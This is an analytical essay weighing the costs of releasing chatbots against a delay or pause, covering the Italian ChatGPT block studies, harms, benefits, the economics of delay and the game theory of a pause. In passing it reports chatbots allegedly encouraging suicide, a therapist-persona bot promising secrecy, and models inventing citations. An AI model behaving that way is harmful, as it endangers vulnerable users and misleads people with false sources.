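Suppose Italian programmers made 50 contributions a week before the block and 44 during it, while French programmers went from 48 to 45. Italian output fell by six and French output by three, so the estimated effect of the block is a loss of three contributions a week. This estimate is correct only if Italian output would have changed by the same amount as French output without the block. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether output in the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier weeks.

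Three of the studies use records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) looked at the first days of the block. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with a larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for 16 weeks. The fourth, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), examined share prices.

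| Study | Who was compared | Period of the block covered | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France | First five working days, in two parts | Software releases down about 50% for two working days, then normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No overall loss; less experienced programmers did better |
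| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Output down 6.4%; novices lost most |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 Italian companies and 228 similar European ones | All four weeks | Shares of exposed companies about 9% behind |

### Programmers without ChatGPT

The 50 percent figure refers to software releases, finished versions that other people can download, rather than to all the work programmers did. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. On the first two working days of the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the true drop could have been between roughly a tenth and nine-tenths of the usual share. Total activity did not fall significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed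 no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. On the ban's first working day, Italian searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on a 100-point scale. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9 percent higher that week.

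In their larger study, they found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work, except that Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes.

One explanation is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and beginners could not tell. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted people, a possibility the GitHub records cannot rule out.

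Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse. The newest quarter of programmers produced 15.2 percent less during the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended, while the output of more experienced programmers did not change significantly. Programmers also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that was weaker. After the block, Italian programmers reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6 percent more than they had before. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's return freed some of the programmers' time.

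### Why the results conflict

Bonabi and colleagues think Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss because their study covered only a few days. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, given Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates. Compared with the last week before the block, Italian output was down 7.9 percent in the first week, then 2.9, 0.7 and 7.4 percent in the next three. The first week, which Kreitmeir and Raschky had studied, had the largest fall and the only statistically significant one.

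The estimated average loss also depends on which earlier weeks are used as the baseline. In the first two weeks of February, Italian output was about 6 percent higher, relative to France and Portugal, than just before the block. That could easily be chance, but it raises the baseline average that Bonabi and colleagues used. A rough calculation from their weekly figures reproduces the 6.4 percent loss when the baseline includes all eight earlier weeks, but gives about 4 percent when it includes only the last four.

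The studies also measure activity and experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer had done anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each programmer did. One study classed roughly the newer half of accounts as less experienced, while the other classed the newest quarter as novices. These differences may account for some of the disagreement, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they used counts. Why novices gained in one study and lost in the other remains unexplained.

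The studies even disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Bard and Claude were still accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, neither had launched in Europe yet, and Bard arrived there in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard, so Bonabi and colleagues are probably right at least about that date. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in projects it supported and projects it did not, which suggests that few people switched to it.

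### What investors thought

Bertomeu and colleagues treated companies in information and professional services as the most exposed to the block, since ChatGPT could help with more of their work. During the four-week block, these companies' shares did about 9 percent worse than expected, based on similar European companies. Younger and smaller companies also fell behind, by about 7 percent. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change, so other companies may have gained, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

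A month without ChatGPT cannot by itself explain a 9 percent fall in a company's value. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit reduces that value by only about 0.6 percent. Investors must have been reacting to something larger, such as the prospect that Italy would keep restricting AI. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this may be why the shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

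The lack of a rebound also means that the cause may have been unrelated to ChatGPT. Bertomeu and colleagues looked at a credit agency's warning about Italy in August 2022 to check whether these companies usually suffer more from bad news about the country, and found no such pattern. That makes this explanation less likely, but something else could still have hurt Italian technology companies in April 2023.

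Their evidence on financial analysts is easier to interpret, because they compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Both groups received news about the companies, but only the analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT. Those analysts became about 11 percentage points less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. This suggests that some office workers had come to depend on ChatGPT within four months of its launch.

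### From one country's month to a general pause

These studies recorded code, forecasts and share prices. None measured the benefits the Garante was seeking, namely fewer children using ChatGPT and safer personal data. They can therefore help estimate the harm the block did, but not whether its benefits outweighed that harm. They also provide no evidence about bias, which the Garante did not require OpenAI to reduce.

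Italians had already built ChatGPT into their work when the ban cut them off overnight, so some of the disruption came from broken habits and the search for workarounds. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back in 2022, people would have had no such habits to break, but they would have missed whatever they could have learned to do with it, and that loss would have grown with time. The ban therefore probably caused more immediate disruption than a delayed launch would have, and it provides very little evidence about what people would lose in a delay of a year or more.

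The comparison with other countries also means that the Italian figures could be too high or too low for a general pause. If an Italian company loses a customer to a French rival that still has ChatGPT, that counts as a loss for Italy in the study, although Europe as a whole may have lost nothing. Under a general pause, the French company would have no such advantage. But Italians with a VPN could still reach ChatGPT, which makes the measured effects smaller, and a VPN would have been useless if OpenAI had switched ChatGPT off everywhere.

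Three of the four studies also cover only programmers who publish their code on GitHub. These programmers had more reason than most people to use ChatGPT and were better able to get around a block, so their experience is a poor guide to how a pause would have affected teachers, nurses or schoolchildren.

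## What release cost and what delay would have cost

Italy's ban lasted four weeks and affected one country. People around the world have now used chatbots for four years, which gives us better evidence for comparing the harm their release did with the benefits a delay would have withheld. By 2021 researchers had forecast most of the harms people now report. The size of each harm matters, and so does how much of it would have happened without language models.

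### Influence campaigns and election fakes

Governments and hired propagandists have used language models much as OpenAI feared when it held back GPT-2. In October 2026 the cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the company had banned accounts behind two campaigns. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention.

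The link to language models is well established here because OpenAI can see how its customers use its models. The effect on public opinion is unknown, and OpenAI cannot see campaigns that use other companies' models. The Russian campaign used ChatGPT for only part of its work and also relied on local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

Election fakes are less closely linked to the release of language models. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Their uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to inventing a monologue by a Senate candidate. Such advertisements depend mainly on image, video and voice generators, and holding back ChatGPT would not have stopped anyone from developing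 those.

### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) for the first time counted internet crime complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

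Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in a year. AI would explain only about a fifth of that rise, even if criminals could not have stolen any of the $893 million without it and had stolen nothing with it the year before.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) points out that the true figure may be much higher. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written email does not reveal whether AI wrote it. But the count also includes cloned voices and faked videos, which do not require a language model. The forecast of AI-assisted fraud has come true, but the part language models played remains unmeasured because nobody has separated their use from these other methods.

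### Personal data

Weidinger and colleagues worried in 2021 that models would reveal private facts from their training text. A troubling recent case instead involves what people confided to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets them talk with invented characters. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The company went bankrupt, and by November 2026 it was offering its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had objected in court.

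According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults' conversations will move to the new owner.

Any bankrupt website may try to sell its users' records, but people tell a chatbot posing as a therapist things they would not tell an online shop. A law limiting what companies may keep and sell would have helped more than further testing of the model before release, which would not have prevented such a sale. No good estimate exists of how much personal data language models have exposed in total.

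### False citations

The best-measured harm is that models invent sources. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases made up by ChatGPT (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected 2,334 cases in which courts dealt with such material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small "all things considered". His database cannot include inventions that no court noticed, and it is a poor guide to subtler errors, such as an argument that damages the client's case.

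In science the trend has gone the other way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four research archives for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). They looked up each title in large databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they didn't find. A search like this always misses some real references, for example because of odd formatting, so they treated the failure rate before 2023 as the baseline and attributed only the excess to language models.

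The four archives gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August, these made up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which serves the social sciences and law. Most appeared in small numbers in otherwise normal papers. Reviewers caught few of them, and 85.3 percent of the invented references in biologists' early drafts remained in the published articles.

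Invented references were more common in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing and in fields where such writing was more common. This pattern and the timing firmly link the invented references to language models, but their number is less certain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers over a little more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for a single month in one biomedical archive. The figures probably differ because Topaz and colleagues counted references they identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. Both studies found a steep rise. Topaz and colleagues found that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

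In tests from 2023, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of the references it supplied and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). If OpenAI had waited 15 weeks and launched its chatbot with GPT-4, it would have cut the share by two-thirds. But the number of fabricated references in published papers rose tenfold after GPT-4 came out, as more researchers relied on the models. The steepest rise that Zhao and colleagues found began in mid-2024, perhaps because companies had added tools that search for sources and write the reference list. Those tools did not exist in 2022, so a single check that year could not have covered them.

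### Young people looking for work

Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, while experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) takes this figure from economists at Stanford University, who blame AI for the decline because it does beginners' tasks most easily.

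Hamel and Zanini contrast it with a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for these jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT came out. So something else must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. Of the harms forecast in 2021, this one could affect the most people, and its link to language models is among the most disputed.

### Emotional dependence and deaths

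Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks of language models in their 2021 survey, but they did not include emotional dependence as a separate risk. They knew that people might turn to chatbots for psychotherapy, and doctors had already seen a GPT-3 chatbot endorse an invented patient's suicide. The researchers expected people to trust human-like chatbots too much or reveal too much to them. They also wrote that they had probably missed some risks that would become visible only with time.

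Ordinary tests, which grade one answer at a time, can easily miss this harm. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) explains that each reply in such a conversation may be fluent, warm and suitable, while the series gradually changes what a person believes and whom they rely on.

Families have sued OpenAI over several deaths. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a woman who died after she stopped taking her epilepsy medicine alleged that ChatGPT had helped her stop. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has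 tested the claim that this contributed to her death. The conversations may be on record, but a suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

The only large-scale estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

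| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The numbers are also rough, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. They do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many people in any group of 800 million are already in distress, and some may have found help through the chatbot.

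OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by about 65 percent. On a test of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, 91 percent of the updated model's answers met the company's standard, compared with 77 percent for the earlier version. The clinicians who judged a separate set of answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

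OpenAI made these improvements after nearly three years of public use, so a defender of early release can fairly say the company learned from that use. But OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before each release. Clinicians could have helped write such tests in 2022. OpenAI also promised in *Helping people when they need it most* to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had learned in February 2023 that long conversations could make Bing behave in ways its designers had not intended, which gave other developers a reason to test long conversations.

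Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the chatbot service at auction for just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the auction's winner a mystery. The bankruptcy does not prove the families' allegations, and the service will stay open under its new owner.

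### Gains at work

In an early study of the benefits, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, the economists Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those given access finished about 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a similar trial with 758 management consultants and GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it were about 25 percent faster and did better work. On a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

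Both experiments lasted hours. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-service workers as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers using it resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. The company introduced the assistant, which was built on an earlier OpenAI model, before ChatGPT existed. A pause in releasing chatbots to the public would not necessarily have stopped it.

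Such gains are hard to see in a whole economy. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its ten-year average. The Decoder reports that he thinks AI is part of the reason, but adds that the growth might come from spending on data centres rather than from people using AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas had thought the gains too small to appear in national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026.

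### Clinics and classrooms

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits judged that these clinicians made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than colleagues without the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they felt afterward. OpenAI helped to run the study. Because the clinics had carefully adapted the tool to their own work, the study is good evidence for approving one medical use at a time, but weaker evidence for letting everyone ask a general chatbot about their symptoms.

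Trials of AI tutors have produced conflicting results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with a tutor built on Google's Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with the stronger pupils gaining most. A gain of 0.26 would move an average pupil ahead of about 60 percent of the class, and it exceeds a typical year's progress there.

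*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course among 30 instructors at an American university. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the tutor, which would put an average student there ahead of only about 36 percent of students in the other sections. One possible reason for the difference from the Sierra Leone result is that teachers there directed how pupils used the tool, while students who work alone may use it to avoid thinking through the work themselves. The two studies also measured different things, and neither result can be generalized to AI in education as a whole.

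### What a free chatbot is worth

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers the researchers estimated A(p), the share of users who would accept p dollars. The average value of a month's access is then

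∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − A(p)] dp

which adds up the share who would refuse, over every amount from nothing to $500. In March 2026 this came to $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, it gives a yearly benefit of $172 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but a slightly lower value for each.

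About 12 percent of users would not give up the tools even for $500, and they account for $60 (0.12 × $500) of the $124.50. The median user would have given them up for about $11. The median was about $3 in July 2025 and 52 cents in a small survey in December 2024.

The question was hypothetical, so respondents may have misjudged what they would do. Those who refused $500 to give up a chatbot may depend on it for their living, or may not have taken the question seriously. Respondents also had to imagine giving up something that everyone else kept. Someone who uses a chatbot to write better job applications than rival candidates would lose less if the rivals had to give it up too. However, the researchers' $500 cap lowers the average, which also excludes companies' own gains.

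### The sum for a two-year delay

Suppose every developer had kept its chatbots from the public from November 2022 until November 2024, while research continued. The cost would be

benefit lost − gain from a better product − harm avoided

A two-year delay would have deprived people of the benefits they got from chatbots in that time. The gain from a better product is easy to overstate, because chatbots in 2025 were much better than ChatGPT had been in 2022 even without a delay. Only improvements caused by the delay itself count as a gain. The delay might instead have left chatbots worse than they otherwise would have been, because developers would have lost two years of feedback and income.

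A two-year delay would have prevented harm only if someone had used the time to fix the models' faults. Otherwise, the first users would have encountered the same faults in 2024.

Collis has estimated the total benefit to Americans in 2024 at $97 billion, based on 82.3 million users and an average value of $98 a month. No comparable survey exists for 2023, so the calculation below assumes half that amount. The second column replaces the $98 average with the December 2024 median of 52 cents. The median doesn't reflect how much the biggest beneficiaries gain, so this estimate is too low, but it shows how much of the total comes from them.

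| | At the average value | At the median value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit lost in 2023 and 2024 | $145 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Two years of reported AI-related fraud, at the 2025 level | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| How much more valuable the delay would have to make chatbots in 2025 and 2026 to offset the loss | 50% | 4% |
| Deaths the delay would have to prevent to offset the loss | about 10,600 | about 60 |

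The fraud row favors delay because it assumes that waiting would have prevented every reported case. This barely affects the first column, but in the second the prevented fraud exceeds the whole cost of the delay. The last row uses $13.7 million per death, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. Whether the delay would have been worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on how much chatbots were worth to their early users, the least certain number in the calculation.

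The loss could also be larger than the table suggests, because the table assumes that people in 2025 would have adopted chatbots as if there had been no delay. If they had instead started slowly, as they did in 2023, by the end of 2026 they would have missed benefits like those of 2025 and 2026. That comes to about $290 billion at the average value and $20 billion at the median. For the United States alone, the full range runs from less than $1 billion to nearly $300 billion. A loss in the tens of billions seems more plausible than either end, but nobody could defend a precise figure.

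A delay of only six months would have cost much less, about $24 billion at the 2023 rate using the average value, or about $130 million using the median. Both figures are probably too high for the first six months, when few people used chatbots for anything important. OpenAI could have used that time for outside studies like those done on GPT-2, and for tests of how ChatGPT answered people in distress.

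Another way to price a delay is by lost national income. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. If that gain builds up evenly over ten years and a delay pushes it back by two, the economy in 2035 would be 0.3 percent smaller, or about $90 billion at today's size. Penn Wharton's economists acknowledge that the forecast rests on early and limited data. A pause for consumer chatbots might also have left business uses such as the customer-service assistant in place, which would have delayed much less of the gain.

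Several entries in the table have no monetary estimate. Nobody knows how many applicants lost a job to a biased program, or how many voters believed a forged document. An invented reference may waste ten minutes of a reader's time, but there is no agreed way to value the loss of trust when readers can no longer assume that cited papers exist. Pupils who learned less because a chatbot did their homework may not feel the effects for years. Some benefits are missing too, such as when a patient went to hospital because a chatbot recognised the symptoms. And if ChatGPT's success sped up the race to build more dangerous systems, that effect could outweigh everything in the table.

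### Who gained and who paid

Users gained far more than the companies did, if the survey figures are even roughly right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of $172 billion in value to users with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14 billion. The gains went mainly to regular users, whose median value was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Men and people who used chatbots at work also valued them more, while a college degree made no clear difference.

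Some of the losses fell on people other than the models' users. Americans over 60 reported $7.7 billion in losses to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, though nobody knows how much of it involved AI. Applicants rejected by a biased program may never have used a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent, and credit men slightly more often than real references do. Less famous researchers therefore lose some recognition without ever knowing it.

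Release sometimes helped and harmed the same group. Most court cases with fabricated material involve people without a lawyer, Hicks notes, and many of them turned to AI because they could not get one. Beginners in customer service gained most from an AI assistant, but if the Stanford economists are right, companies also hired fewer beginners.

One person's gain does not compensate another person for harm unless somebody pays. The families suing OpenAI can hope to collect from a company with a large income, but people with claims against Character.AI will probably have to share what is left of it with its other creditors.

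## Could a pause have been made to hold?

The calculations for a two-year delay depended on every developer keeping its chatbots from the public. In 2022 no American law required that, and no company could be sure its rivals would wait. Each had a reason to release first, even if all of them would have liked more time.

### Why two careful companies may both release

Suppose two companies have equally good chatbots, and each must decide whether to release now or spend a year fixing known faults. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to them, with company A's figure first.

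| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A releases | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If two competing companies both wait, each sells a better product and runs less risk of a scandal. If both release, they share the market for a flawed product. If only one releases, it takes most of the customers and leaves its rival with very little.

Company A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 7 instead of 6, and if B releases, A gets 3 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both release and get 3, when they could have got 6 by both waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both companies want to be careful, they can end up releasing because neither can rely on the other to wait.

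### Google and LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two engineers who had helped build LaMDA wanted the public to have it, and they left Google and founded Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting a limited number of people try restricted demonstrations of LaMDA, but it offered no general chatbot.

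After ChatGPT's launch, Google's executives told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. But on 6 February 2023, 68 days after the launch, the company announced Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

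Anthropic also had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023. At least two companies were therefore holding back capable chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both released theirs within four months.

Google doesn't quite fit the payoff table. It made its money from advertisements beside search results, so a faulty chatbot threatened its existing business, and it seems to have been willing to wait as long as others did. OpenAI had no such business to protect, and a pause that suits most companies can still fail because of one with less to lose.

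### What would make waiting pay

A government can change the companies' choices by punishing early release. If the fine is F and the chance of catching a company that breaks the pause is q, the expected penalty is qF. In the example, a company gains 1 by releasing if its rival waits, and 2 if its rival releases. An expected penalty below 1 doesn't change either company's choice, and one above 2 makes both wait. Between 1 and 2, each company waits only if it expects the other to wait, so a believable promise can be enough to get both to wait. Without a penalty, a company gains by releasing even if it fully trusts its rival's promise to wait.

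The chance of getting caught, q, depends on what the pause covers. Nobody can secretly offer a chatbot to the general public, so q is close to 1 for a release pause, and a fine slightly above 2 would be enough. But a company might be able to hide a training run. If inspectors caught only one in ten prohibited runs, the fine would have to exceed 20.

Companies that compete for years can also punish each other. If A breaks an agreement, B can stop waiting too, and from then on A gets 3 a year instead of 6. Let δ be the weight a company gives to each year's result compared with the year before. A does better by keeping the agreement if

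6 > 7(1 − δ) + 3δ

which means that δ must be above 0.25. If B takes an extra year to notice, A enjoys the 7 for two years and δ must be above 0.5. A start-up that is running out of money gives little weight to next year. Retaliation is also a weak threat to a company that expects the first popular chatbot to keep its customers for good.

Every additional company makes a voluntary pause less likely to hold. If each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping to the pause for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two companies, 59 percent with five, and 35 percent with ten.

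### How long a leader could have waited

A company far enough ahead of its rivals can wait for a while without losing its place. Tamkin and colleagues report that several participants at the October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 thought developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. Some added that copying would get easier as technology improved. Many wanted the leading developers to use the time to set standards for the field.

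The students who copied GPT-2 needed about six months, but copying GPT-3 took longer. The South Korean company Naver announced a model of similar size in May 2021, about a year after OpenAI had described GPT-3, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs offered one commercially that August. Meta shared a model as large as GPT-3 with researchers in May 2022. Size is only a rough guide to quality, but the workshop's estimate looks somewhat too short for that generation.

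The lead had shrunk by 2026, at least over developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

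Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure by another method, using data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length they could manage doubled every 5.5 months. The open models were therefore

log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about four months.

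These figures come from a period when the leading developers kept releasing their models. Competitors can study a public model's answers and train their own models on them, and a popular product attracts investors to the whole field. If the leading developers had kept their best models private, others would probably have taken longer to catch up.

Whether a pause could have held also depends on what is paused. A company that stops training loses its technical lead month by month, while one that only delays release loses the chance to reach customers first. In November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots they could have released, so OpenAI had little technical lead to protect it and could have delayed its own release only for as long as they delayed theirs.

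### When the files are public

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, begins a list of important open-weight releases with Llama, the Meta model whose files leaked in early 2023.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest version of Llama into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions. They used 52,000 training examples generated with one of OpenAI's models, and spent less than $600. Alpaca was much less capable than GPT-4, and its answers often included made-up facts. But from then on, anyone with modest technical skills and a good computer could run a basic chatbot, even if the large companies paused their own work.

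A release pause that began after people had downloaded models could have kept better chatbots from the public, but it could not have taken those models back. It would still have reduced the number of users, because most people will not download a model and set it up themselves. Fraudsters and propagandists are among the most willing to do that, so the pause would have been least effective against the misuse it was partly meant to prevent.

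A pause would also have needed the cooperation of other countries. All four models that Lambert lists for the first eight months of 2026 come from Chinese companies. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated banning open-weight models that summer and decided against it.

### Chips and data centres

A training pause has a different weak point. Research papers and code can cross a border in seconds, but training a large model takes a great deal of specialised hardware. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

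6 × parameters × words (or parts of words) in the training text

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens). An A100, one of the leading AI chips of 2022, can do roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. At that rate, the job would take a thousand A100s about a month, or a single one about 80 years.

Training the most powerful models now takes many thousands of chips, which need buildings, cooling and enormous amounts of electricity. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so governments can track where the chips go. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did so for military reasons, but the policy shows that controlling hardware was already practical.

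A limit on computing hardware weakens with time. If better chips and training methods together cut the number of chips needed to train a model like GPT-3 from 1,000 to 100, inspectors have to either lower the threshold and monitor many more sites, or accept that more people can train a model that capable.

*Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disagreement between two speakers over a pause at a New York Times conference in November 2026. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for specialised models such as those that predict protein shapes. Companies could keep selling their existing models and spend the time making them more secure. Hendrycks had once favoured narrower technical rules, but said the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant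 company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's objection is weak for a pause of a year or two on the largest runs, which only a small number of data centres can handle. It gets stronger the longer the pause lasts, since ordinary computers eventually become powerful enough for such runs. Hendrycks's proposal would also leave the bias in existing models unchanged, as the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have done.

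### Halts in biology and farming

Scientists and governments have halted other technologies for a time, with some success.

| Halt | Who had to comply | How easily others could see a breach | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 to February 1975 | The few laboratories that had mastered the technique | Hard to see in the laboratory, but scientists want to publish | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar |
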